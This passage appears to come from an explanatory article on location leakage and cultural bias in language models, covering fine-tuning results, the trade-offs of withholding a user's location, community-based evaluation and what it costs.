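Leaving out the user's location is the surest way to prevent leakage, since models almost never named the user's country without a location cue. Training a model to ignore the cue has worked much less well. Col and Chan fine-tuned two models on examples that paired different countries with the same neutral answer. Leakage went from 13.74 to 13.56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 12.80 to 12.88 per cent in Qwen3-8B, and neither change was statistically significant.

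They conclude that light fine-tuning cannot remove a bias that pretraining has built in. They tested only two models with one training recipe, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. Skobelev and colleagues greatly changed how varied their models' answers were with the same technique, low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters.

Withholding the location can also make answers worse. When a question does not name a country, models often give the American answer, so a user in Mexico who asks about tax is better off if the system has her location. A product could pass on the location for tax questions and withhold it for metaphors. Wrongly withholding it can be the more serious mistake, since the wrong emergency number could be dangerous, while an unwanted mention of Kiribati is a nuisance. When it is unclear whether the location matters, the system could prompt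 the user to clarify.

Col and Chan also call for user controls over hidden location data. Companies sometimes need a location only for technical purposes, such as reducing delays or keeping logs, and then they don't need to include it in the model's input.

### Evaluation by people from the places concerned

Someone has to judge whether any of these remedies has improved the output. In a review of 27 studies of culture in generative AI, Kiden and colleagues found that researchers usually measure culture through stand-ins such as nationality, food or clothing. Only two studies relied mainly on evaluation by communities. They then worked with 59 people from 19 countries to develop a method that combines scores with open questions. A central conclusion from the workshops was that members of a culture should judge how a system portrays it.

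Such evaluators can notice errors that an outsider or an automatic test would miss, and they can explain what harm a picture might do. But they often disagree, as the Swiss group did about lederhosen. Kiden and colleagues cite a study that found automatic measures inconsistent with human perceptions, and human judgments of culture unreliable and hard to repeat.

The choice of evaluators also matters. Kiden and colleagues judged pictures of their own cultures and invited other members of those cultures to join them, but the researchers all work at British universities. An academic who has moved to Britain may see pictures of Uganda differently from a farmer who lives there.

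Cost is the greatest obstacle. A single round with 30 evaluators for each of 193 countries would need 5,790 people, and it would have to be repeated because developers release new models every few months and cultures change. It would be cheaper to have people identify the problems, turn these into automatic tests for each new model, and return to the evaluators from time to time. But developers might then improve only what the tests measure.

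Stranisci and colleagues suggest involving communities before a filter or guardrail is used. Members of an affected group would say how pretraining text should represent them, and developers would check how much of such text their systems flag. For example, a panel in Honduras could choose 500 pages on the country's history, health and politics that a filter should keep.
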